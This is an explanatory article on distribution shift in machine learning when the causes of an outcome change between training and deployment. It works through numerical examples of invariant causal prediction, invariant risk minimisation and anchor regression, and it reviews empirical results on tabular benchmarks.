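# Generalisation when the causes of an outcome change between training and deployment

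## What does it mean for the causes of an outcome to change?

In supervised learning, an analyst fits a model to past cases to estimate an outcome from a set of inputs, such as a diagnosis from test results or a person's income from census answers. The standard mathematical guarantees for such a model hold when later cases come from the same probability distribution as the earlier ones. Often the distribution is different, for example when a hospital buys a predictor that another hospital trained, or when a bank keeps using last year's model. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift, and they call good performance despite it out-of-distribution generalisation.

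Much of the research concerns changes in the inputs, such as older patients or darker photographs at deployment. The problem is harder when the causes of the outcome differ between training and deployment. People may measure different causes in each setting, an unmeasured cause may take different values, or a cause may start or stop affecting the outcome. People confuse these situations partly because the resulting errors can look alike, and distinguishing them requires some causal vocabulary.

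### Causes, mechanisms and environments

Causal models start from the difference between seeing and acting. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) illustrates this with umbrellas. Someone who sees open umbrellas can infer that it is raining, but closing them won't stop the rain. A table of how often umbrellas and rain occur together is enough to make that inference, but not to predict what closing the umbrellas would do.

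A structural causal model supplies the missing part. It is a set of variables with one equation for each, of the form

X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i)

Here PA_i (for "parents") stands for the other variables that enter directly into the equation, and U_i is random noise, which covers everything the model leaves out. The variables in PA_i are the causes of X_i, and the equation together with its noise is the mechanism of X_i. Arrows drawn from each cause to its effect must never form a loop, and the noise terms are independent of one another. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, points out that the sign := is an assignment from right to left, not a symmetric equation. For example, a formula that gives temperature in terms of altitude can be solved for altitude, but warming a weather station does not change its altitude.

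Here, "cause" means a direct cause, relative to the variables in the model. If smoking brings on a disease only by damaging the lungs, and the model contains both smoking and lung damage, then only lung damage counts as a cause of the disease. Many inputs that are useful for prediction are not causes. A symptom, for example, predicts an illness very well but does not appear in the equation that determines the illness.

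An intervention is a change to one or more of the mechanisms. A hard intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant, while a soft one changes the function or the noise. Interventions need not be deliberate, and Schölkopf and colleagues include drifting tastes and a mismatch between training data and real use as examples. The framework is useful because it assumes modularity, which means that changing one mechanism leaves the others as they were. A predictor built on an unchanged mechanism can then carry over to new places, which is the idea behind invariant prediction. Schölkopf and colleagues also propose the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in a few mechanisms rather than all of them. This is a conjecture about how the world tends to behave and does not follow from the mathematics.

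An environment is a setting with its own data distribution. In medical imaging, *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) treats hospitals or scanners as environments. Each environment also has its own list of measured variables, which Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf (2023) include in their definition in *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models*, alongside the distribution and the prediction task. The predictor is fitted in the training environment and used in the deployment environment, which many papers call the source and the target.

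### What a predictor does with a cause that nobody measured

Three causes are enough to show the problem. Let

Y = X1 + 2·X2 + 3·X3 + noise

where the causes are independent of each other, each has variance 1, and their means are 1, 1 and 2. The noise is independent of the causes, with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that the training environment has records of X1, X2 and Y, and none of X3.

Least squares, the usual way of fitting a predictor of a number, looks for the function f(X1, X2) with the smallest average value of (Y − f(X1, X2))². Take one particular pair of values x1 and x2, and write m for the average outcome among all cases with that pair. If the predictor gives the number c for those cases, its expected squared error is

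E[(Y − c)² | x1, x2] = Var(Y | x1, x2) + (m − c)²

The choice of c has no influence on the variance term, and the other term vanishes when c = m. So, given enough data and a flexible enough function, least squares arrives at the average outcome given the measured inputs. In the example that average is

E[Y | x1, x2] = x1 + 2·x2 + 3·E[X3 | x1, x2] = x1 + 2·x2 + 3·2 = x1 + 2·x2 + 6

We can replace E[X3 | x1, x2] with X3's mean, 2, because X3 is independent of X1 and X2, so knowing them gives no information about it. The residual, which is the observed outcome minus the prediction, equals 3·(X3 − 2) + noise. It has mean 0 and variance 9·1 + 1 = 10, so the predictor's mean squared error is 10, of which 9 comes from the missing cause and 1 from the noise. Always predicting the overall mean of 9 would give an error of 15, while using all three causes could reduce it to 1.

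The intercept of 6 is three times the average of X3 in the training environment, but this can't be seen from the fitted formula. A larger dataset would only make the estimate of 6 more precise. A more powerful model would not help either, because no function of x1 and x2 can have an error below 10 in this environment.

A wrong constant is about the mildest error that can result. Guo and colleagues work out the case in which causes multiply each other, where the mean of the unmeasured cause also affects the slopes. If one adds a term X1·X3 to the example, the best predictor from x1 and x2 becomes 3·x1 + 2·x2 + 6, because the slope on x1 is now 1 plus the average of X3. Dependence between causes can also change the slopes. If X3 in the original equation were half a unit higher on average for every extra unit of X1, the fitted slope on x1 would be 2.5, even though the effect of X1 on the outcome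 had not changed. Such a predictor may work well in the setting where it was trained, but its slopes do not measure what they appear to measure.

### Three ways for the causes to differ

Sometimes the causes stay the same and only what is measured changes. Imagine a city that predicts journey times from road sensors, one of which breaks. The cars on that road still delay everybody as before, but the city's data is missing a column. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) call this a feature shift in *TabFSBench*, a benchmark for models that work on tables of data, and note that it has had little attention compared with shifts in distribution.

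Guo and colleagues study a harder version, in which the deployment environment lacks one cause and has gained another. In their scenario, Laboratory A belongs to a hospital and collects lifestyle factors (X1), blood tests (X2) and diagnoses (Y). Laboratory B does research and collects blood tests (X2) and genomes (X3), but no diagnoses. It wants to predict disease from these data using the model that Laboratory A trained. With the numbers of the example, Laboratory A's model is x1 + 2·x2 + 6, which needs lifestyle data that Laboratory B lacks and does not use genomes. The best formula for Laboratory B would be 2·x2 + 3·x3 + 1, where the 1 is the average contribution of lifestyle. But Laboratory B has no diagnoses from which to learn the 3, and nobody has observed blood tests, genomes and diagnoses for the same patients.

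Guo and colleagues call this out-of-variable generalisation. By their definition the problem arises when no single training environment contains all the variables of the deployment environment, with the outcome counted among them. The broken road sensor therefore falls outside it, since the city's old records held everything. The two laboratories can have this problem even if they draw patients from exactly the same population, so there may be no distribution shift to detect or correct. (Under some assumptions the genome's effect leaves a recoverable trace in Laboratory A's residuals.)

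When the distribution of an unmeasured cause of the outcome shifts, the outcome can change even for the same measured inputs. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on 20,000 Californians to predict from census answers whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its accuracy fell by 10.3 percentage points when they used it in Puerto Rico. They attributed 89% of this loss to different outcomes for the same inputs, and the rest to different inputs. The discrepancy was large among college-educated people in business and educational jobs. They suspected that language was the reason, because such work needs communication skills and most people in Puerto Rico mainly speak Spanish. The dataset didn't include English proficiency. When they added it from the census survey, the drop shrank to 2.1 points.

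This is good evidence that something the original inputs left out differed between the two places. It is weaker evidence that English itself was the cause, since proficiency could be a proxy for other features of the island's labour market, and Liu and colleagues present the case as a heuristic illustration. Adding the same column did not significantly improve the model when they moved it from California to South Dakota. In the three-cause example, the equivalent would be a rise in the mean of X3 from 2 to 4. The equation for Y stays the same, including the coefficient of 3 on X3, but the best predictor from the measured inputs is now x1 + 2·x2 + 12, and the old one is 6 too low on average.

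In the remaining case the equation itself changes. This happened twice within a few years with American student loans. Ordinarily a missed payment lowers the borrower's credit score. According to CBS News, the government paused repayments in March 2020 and they resumed in October 2023. During the one-year grace period that followed, as Fortune (2025) describes, credit bureaus received no reports of missed payments, so missing them did not lower a borrower's score. When the grace period ended, missed payments lowered scores again. Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimated that more than nine million borrowers would face significant drops once delinquencies reappeared on credit reports in the first half of 2025. The blog published *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025) in May, and Fortune reported falls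 of well over 100 points for many people. About 2.4 million of the newly delinquent borrowers had previously had scores above 620, high enough in many cases for a new mortgage or car loan.

A model fitted during the grace period to predict scores from payment behaviour would correctly have given missed student-loan payments no weight. A few months later, it would have been badly wrong even if every borrower had kept behaving the same way. The corresponding change in the example is a cause switching off. X1 stops affecting Y, so the equation becomes Y = 2·X2 + 3·X3 + noise. The best predictor from the measured inputs is then 2·x2 + 6, but the old formula still adds x1.

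Here X1 no longer affects the outcome, but it still varies from case to case, and the old formula still responds to it. If an intervention had instead set X1 to 0 for everybody, the equation for the outcome would be unchanged, so the old formula would still give the right answer.

The distinction between a shifting hidden cause and a changing mechanism is less firm than these cases suggest, because it depends on which variables the model contains. If we add "delinquency on the credit report" to the student-loan model, the scoring equation need not have changed, because the change can be placed in the link from missed payment to report, which broke and was later restored. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) mentions, while developing a theory of hidden causes, that American states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, so who receives them differs from state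 to state. A state's rules could equally be treated as part of the mechanism. Any mechanism change can be rewritten as a change in a hidden cause by putting a switch S into the equation, so that S·X1 replaces X1, and saying that S went from 1 to 0. This relabelling is legitimate but gains very little, because if S was 1 in every training case, the training data contain no information about what happens when it is 0.

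Data from the deployment environment can sometimes show which change took place. Suppose that predictions from x1 and x2 are 6 too high on average. The mean of X3 may have dropped to 0, or X3 may have stopped affecting Y. The variance of the residuals stays at 10 in the first case and falls to 1 in the second, so it distinguishes the two changes even though the average error is the same. But if X3 is now exactly 0 for everyone, no amount of data on X1, X2 and Y can distinguish that from X3 no longer affecting Y.

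### Why this is not ordinary covariate shift

Covariate shift is the kind of distribution shift that machine learning has studied most. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, define it in the usual way, as a change in the distribution of the inputs, P(X), between training and deployment while the distribution of the outcome given the inputs, P(Y | X), stays the same. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have stations at different altitudes, so their records differ, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both, and a formula fitted to one country's records should work tolerably in the other. In the three-cause example, a rise in the mean of X1 from 1 to 5 would be a covariate shift. The predictor x1 + 2·x2 + 6 would still be the best one available, and its error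 would still be 10.

Covariate shift can still do harm, since a model may fit poorly in regions where it saw few training cases. But each input still has a single correct answer that is the same in both environments. When the causes differ, the correct answer for the same input may differ between environments.

The definition does not apply to the two laboratories, because it compares P(Y | X) in two places for the same X. Laboratory A conditions on lifestyle and blood tests, while Laboratory B conditions on blood tests and genomes. When a hidden cause shifts, as X3 did above, the distribution of X1 and X2 stays the same but the distribution of the outcome given X1 and X2 changes, which is the reverse of covariate shift. The same happens when X1 stops affecting the outcome. Monitoring only the inputs would not detect either change.

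Reddy and colleagues set out when exceptions occur. If an unmeasured variable influences the outcome only indirectly, through the measured inputs, a shift in it produces pure covariate shift. If it influences the outcome, and the outcome in turn produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms, the result is label shift. The share of sick people changes, but the symptoms of the sick stay the same. If the variable influences both inputs and outcome directly, all of these distributions can change at once. The type of shift therefore depends on the causal graph, so an analyst who assumes covariate shift is implicitly making an assumption about that graph.

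For tables of social and economic data, the assumption looks poor. Liu and colleagues examined 169 pairs of training and deployment environments in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87.2% of them, a change in the outcome given the inputs accounted for more than half of the loss. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025), an expanded version of the study, covers 8 datasets and 172 pairs. It again finds this kind of shift the most common, and contrasts this with the field's heavy focus on covariate shift. Much of the original study's data comes from the American census and traffic records, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. Liu and colleagues expect the problem to be smaller for images and text, because a picture usually contains most of what one needs to label it, while a row in a census table leaves out much that affects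 a person's income. Their method measures only how much the outcome given the inputs has changed, so it can't distinguish a shift in a hidden cause from a change in the mechanism.

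## When does a predictor built on causes keep working in new environments?

The covariate shift assumption can fail for all the inputs together and still hold for some of them. Suppose that a hospital predicts the severity of a disease from its causes and a blood marker that the disease raises. A second hospital measures the marker with a different test kit. The distribution of severity given all the inputs then differs between the hospitals, but the distribution given the causes alone does not, because the kit does not affect the disease. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) build a theory of prediction that assumes only that some subset of the inputs is an invariant set, meaning that the outcome given those inputs has the same distribution in every environment.

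### The invariance principle

The direct causes of an outcome are natural candidates for the inputs to a predictor that must work in new environments. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the principle that the outcome's distribution given all its direct causes stays the same under any intervention on variables other than the outcome, including the causes themselves.

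A predictor built on causes keeps working after an intervention on variables other than the outcome, Y, because causal mechanisms are modular. The intervention can change how often each combination of causes occurs, but it doesn't change the equation or the noise that determine Y once the causes are fixed.

The predictor has to use all of the outcome's direct causes. In the earlier example, where Y = X1 + 2·X2 + 3·X3 + noise, the distribution of Y given only X1 and X2 changes whenever the distribution of X3 does. A predictor that uses indirect causes can also fail. In the smoking example, a predictor based on smoking will become inaccurate once a new drug protects smokers' lungs, but one based on lung damage will not.

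Peters and colleagues trace this idea to a 1944 work by the economist Trygve Haavelmo, and link it to the term "autonomy", another name for modularity. Bühlmann (2020), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, points out that Haavelmo reasoned from causes to invariance. Inferring causes from invariance in data received little attention until Peters and colleagues took it up.

### Why no other predictor has a smaller worst-case error

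Suppose now that we measure all three causes, and write m for x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3. The causal predictor is m, and its mean squared error is 1, the variance of the noise. We also measure a marker Z, an effect of the outcome that equals Y plus a measurement error of variance 1. Adding Z improves the prediction because it carries information about the noise in Y that the causes lack. The best predictor from all four inputs is m/2 + Z/2, and its mean squared error is 0.5.

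Then a new hospital uses a kit that reads t units too high. The all-features predictor is t/2 too high on average, and its error is 0.5 + t²/4. This error is 25.5 when t = 10 and grows without limit as t increases. The causal predictor doesn't use the marker, so its error is still 1.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a general version. Let S be an invariant set, N the remaining inputs, and f_S the average outcome given the inputs in S. Consider all environments in which the outcome given S has the same distribution as in training, whatever else may change. (The theorem also needs a technical condition on densities.) Over this class, no continuous predictor has a smaller worst-case squared error than f_S. The proof has four steps:

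1. Take any rival predictor f, which may use all the inputs, and any environment Q in the class.
2. Construct another environment P. Keep the joint distribution of the outcome and the inputs in S as it was in Q, but draw the inputs in N independently of both. The outcome given S has not changed, so P belongs to the class as well.
3. In P, the inputs in N carry no information about the outcome. For each fixed value of them, f is just some function of the inputs in S, and no such function has a smaller squared error than the average outcome given S. So the error of f in P is at least as large as that of f_S.
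4. f_S does not use the inputs in N, so its error in P is the same as in Q.

For every environment in which f_S does badly, there is one in which f does at least as badly. The theorem therefore shows only that no rival has a lower worst-case error. The unlimited error comes from linearity. A linear predictor that gives weight b to a non-cause has an extra error that grows like b²t² when that variable shifts by t. The same happens if it gives a true cause the wrong coefficient and that cause shifts. So if every variable except the outcome may shift by any amount, only the causal coefficients keep the error bounded.

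A hospital may care more about its average error than about the worst case. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues study average error by letting the effect of the outcome on a marker vary at random between environments. If that effect averages zero, the predictor that leaves the marker out has an average error in new environments no higher than that of a least-squares fit to the pooled training data. If the effect has a nonzero average, this is true only when it varies enough between environments, so a marker that behaves much the same everywhere is worth using.

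### What the guarantee assumes

The argument for the causal predictor relies on measuring every cause and on a mechanism that never changes. A cause can go unmeasured, though, if it is independent of the measured ones and has the same distribution in every environment, because it then behaves like extra noise.

An analyst with several training environments can test whether a set of inputs is invariant across them, but not whether it will stay invariant at deployment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that nothing useful can follow without assuming that it will. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) also calls the general problem unsolvable without assumptions. In the student-loan case, a model of credit scores could have passed every test of invariance across the fifty states during the grace period, and it would still have failed in all of them once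 reporting resumed.

Liu and colleagues found that most large accuracy losses in their tables came from a change in the outcome given all the inputs together. This does not rule out invariance, because a smaller invariant set of inputs could have existed in some of those cases, as it does in the example of the test kits.

The theorem also allows shifts of unlimited size. If the shifts are limited, the causal predictor may not be the best choice. In the marker example, it has a smaller error than the all-features predictor only when the new kit is off by more than about 1.4 units.

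Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, prove that an image classifier that relies only on causal factors and fits the training environment as well as possible is also optimal at deployment. Their proof further requires that every value of the causal factors found at deployment also occurred in training. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues avoid this requirement by assuming a linear equation, because a straight line fitted to values between 0 and 2 also gives a prediction at 10, although that prediction is right only if the relationship is still linear there.

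An invariant set need not consist of causes. For example, if every hospital uses the same kit, the marker belongs in the set, and including it halves the error. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) describes, under certain conditions, the largest set of inputs for which the average outcome given those inputs stays the same in a new environment, provided that interventions there affect only the variables they already affected in training. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) shows that using all of this stable information is not always optimal, because a smaller subset can have a lower worst-case error. The proof above does not rule this out, because it relies on constructing an environment in which every rival does badly, and that is not always possible in the paper's more general setting.

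### Invariant causal prediction

If nobody knows which inputs are causes, data from several environments can help to find them. The method of Peters and colleagues, invariant causal prediction, works as follows in its faster version:

1. Choose a subset of the inputs, pool the data from all environments, and fit a linear regression of the outcome on that subset.
2. Compare the residuals between environments, using one test for equal means and another for equal variances. Reject the subset if the difference is statistically significant at a chosen level, such as 5%.
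3. Repeat this for every subset, including the empty one, which predicts the overall average for everybody.
4. Return the inputs that appear in all the accepted subsets.

With probability of at least 95%, the intersection contains only causes. The true set of causes is invariant, so the test wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time. Whenever the test accepts the true set, every variable in the intersection belongs to that set.

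The three causes and the marker have 16 subsets. Suppose the second hospital has different averages for X2 and X3 and a different kit, but the same distribution of X1. With enough data, and barring coincidences, only {X1, X2, X3} and {X2, X3} pass. The subset {X2, X3} passes because leaving out X1 adds the same amount of noise in both hospitals. The method therefore returns X2 and X3. Both are causes, but X1 is missing, and a predictor without it has an error of 2 instead of 1.

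This caution makes the method a poor tool for prediction, as Rojas-Carulla and colleagues point out. If all the training environments are identical, every subset of inputs passes, including the empty one, so the method selects no inputs. The only prediction left is the average, which has an error of 15 in the example. Their own algorithm runs similar tests but picks the accepted subset with the smallest error on held-out data. With identical environments, it would use all the inputs.

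More variety between environments makes the causes easier to identify. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that separate interventions on each variable other than the outcome are enough to identify all the causes, and in some graphs a single intervention on the right cause is enough. In their simulations, which covered 100 settings, their method kept false selections to the guaranteed 5%, while each of the other methods exceeded 40% in some settings. Their method was the best at finding the exact set of causes in only 23 settings, while a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise was the best in 54. Computation also limits their method. Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, so with many inputs the analyst has to narrow down the list first.

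A hidden cause that also influences the measured inputs can make the method return indirect causes. Bühlmann explains that the result then still contains only variables that affect the outcome directly or through others, with the same probability as before, provided the environments do not act on the hidden cause and no effects cancel out exactly. If the distribution of a hidden cause differs between the training environments, usually no subset passes and the method returns the empty set. This happens if X3 is unmeasured and averages 2 in one hospital and 4 in the other. The method also returns the empty set when the mechanism itself differs between training environments.

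The method can return an empty result either because the environments were so similar that even the empty subset passed, or because they differed in a way that made every subset fail. The analyst can tell which from the list of accepted subsets. In their work on yeast genes, Peters and colleagues made no prediction unless at least one subset fitted reasonably well. They also suggest that an analyst who suspects the mechanism changed in only a few environments could accept a subset if it is invariant across all but that number. None of these measures helps if the mechanism first changes at deployment, because the method then returns the causes as usual and the predictor built on them fails.

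### Invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation

Searching through subsets makes little sense for a photograph, because no single pixel is a cause of anything. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed learning suitable features instead. A function Φ turns the raw input into features, and a second function w predicts the outcome from them. With R_e for the average error in environment e, the objective is

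minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, such that w has the smallest possible R_e(w∘Φ) in every training environment e

In other words, given the features, the same final step has to be the best one in every environment. In the hospital example, features that include only the causes satisfy this condition, but including the marker violates it because the best constant to add then differs between kits.

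*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes this problem as generally infeasible to solve, because it contains a further minimisation for each environment. The practical version, known as IRMv1, replaces the condition with a penalty. It fixes w at the number 1, writes f for the whole predictor, and minimises

Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ·(dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The derivative is zero when scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the error in that environment. A larger λ gives this condition more weight relative to accuracy.

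The main theorem for the original invariant risk minimisation objective shows that, for linear models, a predictor that is invariant across sufficiently diverse training environments is invariant across all the environments considered. The diversity condition is demanding, as adding a second marker to the example shows. Suppose that each marker equals the outcome plus its own error of variance 1. The second hospital's kits read 1 unit too high for one marker and 1 unit too low for the other, so the average of the two markers is unbiased in both hospitals. A predictor that combines the causes with this average is invariant in training and has an error of 1/3, compared with 1 for the causal predictor, so invariant risk minimisation selects it. In a third hospital where both kits read 10 units too high, its error is about 45.

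A third training hospital, with kits off in different proportions, would have exposed the problem. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) prove more generally that, for linear models, the method can select a predictor that relies on unstable features unless the training environments outnumber those features. For nonlinear models, they construct predictors that nearly satisfy the penalty in training but behave like ordinary ones in environments that are different enough. Invariant causal prediction is safer in the two-marker case because it accepts both the subset with the two markers and the subset without them, so the intersection of the accepted subsets excludes the markers.

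*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath et al., 2021) shows that the practical version of invariant risk minimization can miss the natural invariance even in very simple problems like those that motivated the method, and can generalise worse than ordinary training. The penalty checks only one number per environment, which is a much weaker requirement than the original condition.

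Risk extrapolation, which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, penalises a different quantity. It minimises

Σ_e R_e(f) + β·Var_e(R_e(f))

where the second term is the variance of the errors across training environments. The hope is that a predictor with equal errors in moderately different environments will also hold up in more extreme ones. The two-marker predictor defeats this as well, because its error is 1/3 in both training hospitals. Equal errors are also not the same thing as invariance. If the outcome is simply noisier in one hospital, the causal predictor has a larger error there, and the penalty counts against it even though its coefficients are right.

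Neither method has an equivalent of the empty set. Suppose again that X3 is hidden and averages 2 in one hospital and 4 in the other, so that the best formulas add 6 and 12 to x1 + 2·x2. Risk extrapolation with a heavy penalty gives x1 + 2·x2 + 9, the same formula as pooling equal amounts of data from each hospital. IRMv1 with a heavy penalty does far worse. It approaches x1 + 2·x2 − 3, which is on average 9 too low in one hospital and 15 too low in the other, because predictions that average zero can satisfy its penalty exactly.

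A mechanism change can also go unnoticed. Suppose all three causes are measured, X1 has mean zero, and X1 affects the outcome in only one of the two hospitals. The predictor 2·x2 + 3·x3 then satisfies the invariant risk minimisation condition, because its predictions are correct on average in both hospitals. Invariant causal prediction would reject X2 and X3 as the set of inputs, because the residuals have a variance of 2 in one hospital and 1 in the other.

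### Anchor regression and shifts of limited size

In practice, test kits differ by a limited amount. If they are never off by more than 1 unit, the causal predictor's worst error is 1 and the all-features predictor's is 0.75. A predictor that gives the marker a weight of 1/3 instead of 1/2 does better than both, with a worst error of 0.67. More generally, according to *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021), it has been known for decades that causal models withstand arbitrarily strong disturbances to variables other than the outcome, but they often predict less well than other models when the disturbances are bounded.

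Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, give a method for finding such intermediate predictors. It needs an "anchor", a variable that nothing else in the system influences and that accounts for differences within the training data, such as the hospital or the experimental batch. The method splits each residual into the part that the anchor explains and the rest. If the anchor is the hospital, the first part is the hospital's average residual. Anchor regression then minimises

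E[(residual − hospital average)²] + γ·E[(hospital average)²]

With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is least squares. A larger γ penalises the predictor more heavily for errors that don't average to zero within each hospital. If the hospitals affect only the inputs, and vary them in enough ways, the coefficients approach the causal ones as γ grows.

The main theorem states that, for linear models, the quantity above equals the largest mean squared error over all shifts up to a certain size in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data. The maximum squared size of these shifts is proportional to γ. Minimising the penalised error on the training data therefore also minimises the worst error over these shifts, even though nobody has observed them yet.

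Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with one input X and a hidden variable H that affects both X and the outcome:

X = A + H + noise
Y = X + 2·H + noise

The anchor A is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and H and the two noise terms each have variance 1. The causal slope is 1. At deployment, X shifts by a fixed amount instead of varying with A. These equations give the following mean squared errors:

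| Predictor | Slope on X | No shift | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Causal | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The causal predictor's error never changes, but it is 5 rather than 1 because H adds 4 to it. A steeper slope reduces the error from H, since a high X suggests a high H, but it also responds to shifts in X that have nothing to do with H. Least squares beats the causal predictor for shifts of up to 2 units, and anchor regression beats it up to about 3.5. Choosing γ is difficult because it amounts to guessing how far future environments will differ. Bühlmann suggests either deciding this in advance or leaving out some training environments and checking the worst error on them.

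The causal predictor is not protected against shifts in the hidden variable H. If H rises by 3 in this example, the causal slope has an error of 41 and least squares about 19. The rise in H increases both X and Y, and the steeper least-squares slope predicts more of the increase in Y. Rothenhäusler and colleagues find the same pattern in a similar model, where the causal predictor did worse than both least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift.

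Anchor regression can handle a change in the hidden variable if that variable already differed between the training hospitals. The theorem allows the anchor to act on hidden causes, and even on the outcome directly, and it then covers further shifts in the same directions. However, the coefficients no longer measure causal effects. The guarantee does not cover a shift in a direction that the anchor never produced. It also does not cover a cause that stops acting, because the theorem applies only to shifts that add something to a variable and leave every coefficient unchanged. In both cases, anchor regression still returns a predictor, and its output does not indicate that the guarantee no longer applies.

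## On real data, do predictors limited to causes generalise better?

In the examples so far, the causal predictor did better only once a test kit or an input had shifted far enough. Only data can show whether real environments differ by that much. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compared causal and all-features predictors on 16 tasks and found none where the causal predictors did better at deployment. Critics have replied that many of the inputs treated as causal were not stable, and that standard benchmarks rarely contain shifts that would reveal an advantage.

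### Sorting the inputs

All 16 tasks are classification tasks using tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen come from TableShift, a benchmark that Gardner and colleagues published in 2023 for studying distribution shift in tabular data. The shifts are natural. For example, the income predictors are trained on data from the United States outside New England and tested on data from New England. The unemployment predictors are trained on data about people who finished high school and tested on data about people who did not.

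Nastl and Hardt sorted the inputs by hand, using published research and a medical practitioner's advice. They called an input causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. The arguably causal inputs include all of these, plus inputs where the influence may run both ways and inputs with a plausible but uncertain effect on the outcome. An input is anti-causal if the outcome almost certainly affects it and it has no credible effect on the outcome.

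The diabetes task has 25 inputs from a health survey. Four of them counted as causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. The arguably causal set has 17, including those four. Obesity is only in the wider set because, although it raises the risk of diabetes, insulin treatment can also make people gain weight. Diet and exercise are also only in the wider set, since people with diabetes have an incentive to change their habits. Six inputs counted as anti-causal, including high blood pressure, strokes and health insurance. Insurance is in this group because the cost of treatment encourages patients to get it.

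The worst-case theorem requires the set of all direct causes of the outcome, and neither set quite matches that. For diabetes, the strict set leaves out obesity and includes education, which is probably an indirect cause that acts mainly through diet, weight and similar factors. The wider set comes closer, so it tests the theory better, but on a few tasks it is almost the same as the full set. It contains 39 of the 40 inputs for predicting sepsis and 6 of the 7 for predicting lead exposure in children.

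### Training and scoring

For each set of inputs, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 to 23 types of model, including boosted decision trees, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift. They ran 50 trials of each type with different settings and kept the version that was most accurate on held-out data from the training environment. They used no deployment data for training or tuning, which is realistic because someone deploying a model in a new place often has none. The main comparison used about 42,000 trained models.

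They then measured accuracy in both environments, and the difference between the two, which they call the shift gap:

shift gap = accuracy at deployment − accuracy in the training environment

A predictor that is right 85% of the time in training and 80% at deployment has a shift gap of −5 points. The gap matters because a causal predictor might be less accurate overall but lose less accuracy at deployment. But the gap means little by itself, because a predictor that ignores its inputs and always gives the more common answer in training may have almost no gap, or a positive one if that answer is even more common at deployment.

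Here are four of the tasks. The last column gives the approximate range of deployment accuracies in Nastl and Hardt's charts, including predictors that use each of the three sets of inputs and one that always gives the same answer.

| Task | Environments differ by | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal | Accuracy at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Region | 23 | 15 | 4 | 60–80% |
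| Hospital mortality | Type of insurance | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | 87–89% |
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 | 82.5–83.5% |
| Unemployment | Education | 26 | 21 | 11 | 95–96% |

### What they found

In all 16 tasks, the predictors that used all features had the highest accuracy in both environments, within statistical error. Those that used arguably causal features came next, and those that used only strictly causal features came last. In seven tasks, the causal predictors did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

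Limiting predictors to causes did not reduce the loss of accuracy either. Accuracy fell significantly less for the all-features predictors in seven tasks. It fell less for the causal predictors only on hospital mortality, because they predicted the same outcome for every patient. The drops for the all-features and arguably causal predictors were statistically indistinguishable in 15 of the 16 tasks. So the extra features generally improved accuracy without making it less stable.

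These results are more convincing for some tasks than for others. On the income task, the choice of inputs can change accuracy by many points. On the diabetes task, all the predictors are within about one point of each other, because most people do not have diabetes and a predictor that always answers "no" is right more than 82% of the time. Nastl and Hardt therefore also computed balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy among people with the condition and the accuracy among people without it, so a constant answer scores 50%. Their conclusions held, but even the best diabetes predictors scored only around 55%, so we can learn little about any method from this task.

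Five tasks had anti-causal inputs. Predictors using only these inputs did no better in the training environment than always giving the same answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly at deployment. But adding these inputs to the causal ones improved accuracy at deployment in all five tasks, which Nastl and Hardt call astounding. One possible explanation is that an input affects accuracy only when it changes the predicted answer. Suppose that people with high blood pressure have a 30% chance of having diabetes, and that obese older people have a 40% chance. A predictor given either piece of information alone would still answer "no", but someone with all of these characteristics might have a 60% chance, so a predictor given both would answer "yes".

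Methods designed to find stable relationships did not help. Eight tasks had enough training environments for invariant risk minimisation, risk extrapolation and three related methods, but none of these methods did better on any of them than a standard model with the arguably causal inputs. Invariant causal prediction was usable on six tasks. It rejected every subset of the inputs on four of them and found no causes on a fifth. On the sixth, unemployment, it returned two inputs, including a measure of recent work that Nastl and Hardt regard as an effect of being unemployed.

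The four rejections are evidence that no subset of the inputs was invariant even among the training environments, as happens when a hidden cause shifts or the mechanism differs. They do not measure how badly invariance failed. For the income task, the method had data on about 121,000 people, enough for a statistical test to detect differences too small to matter for prediction.

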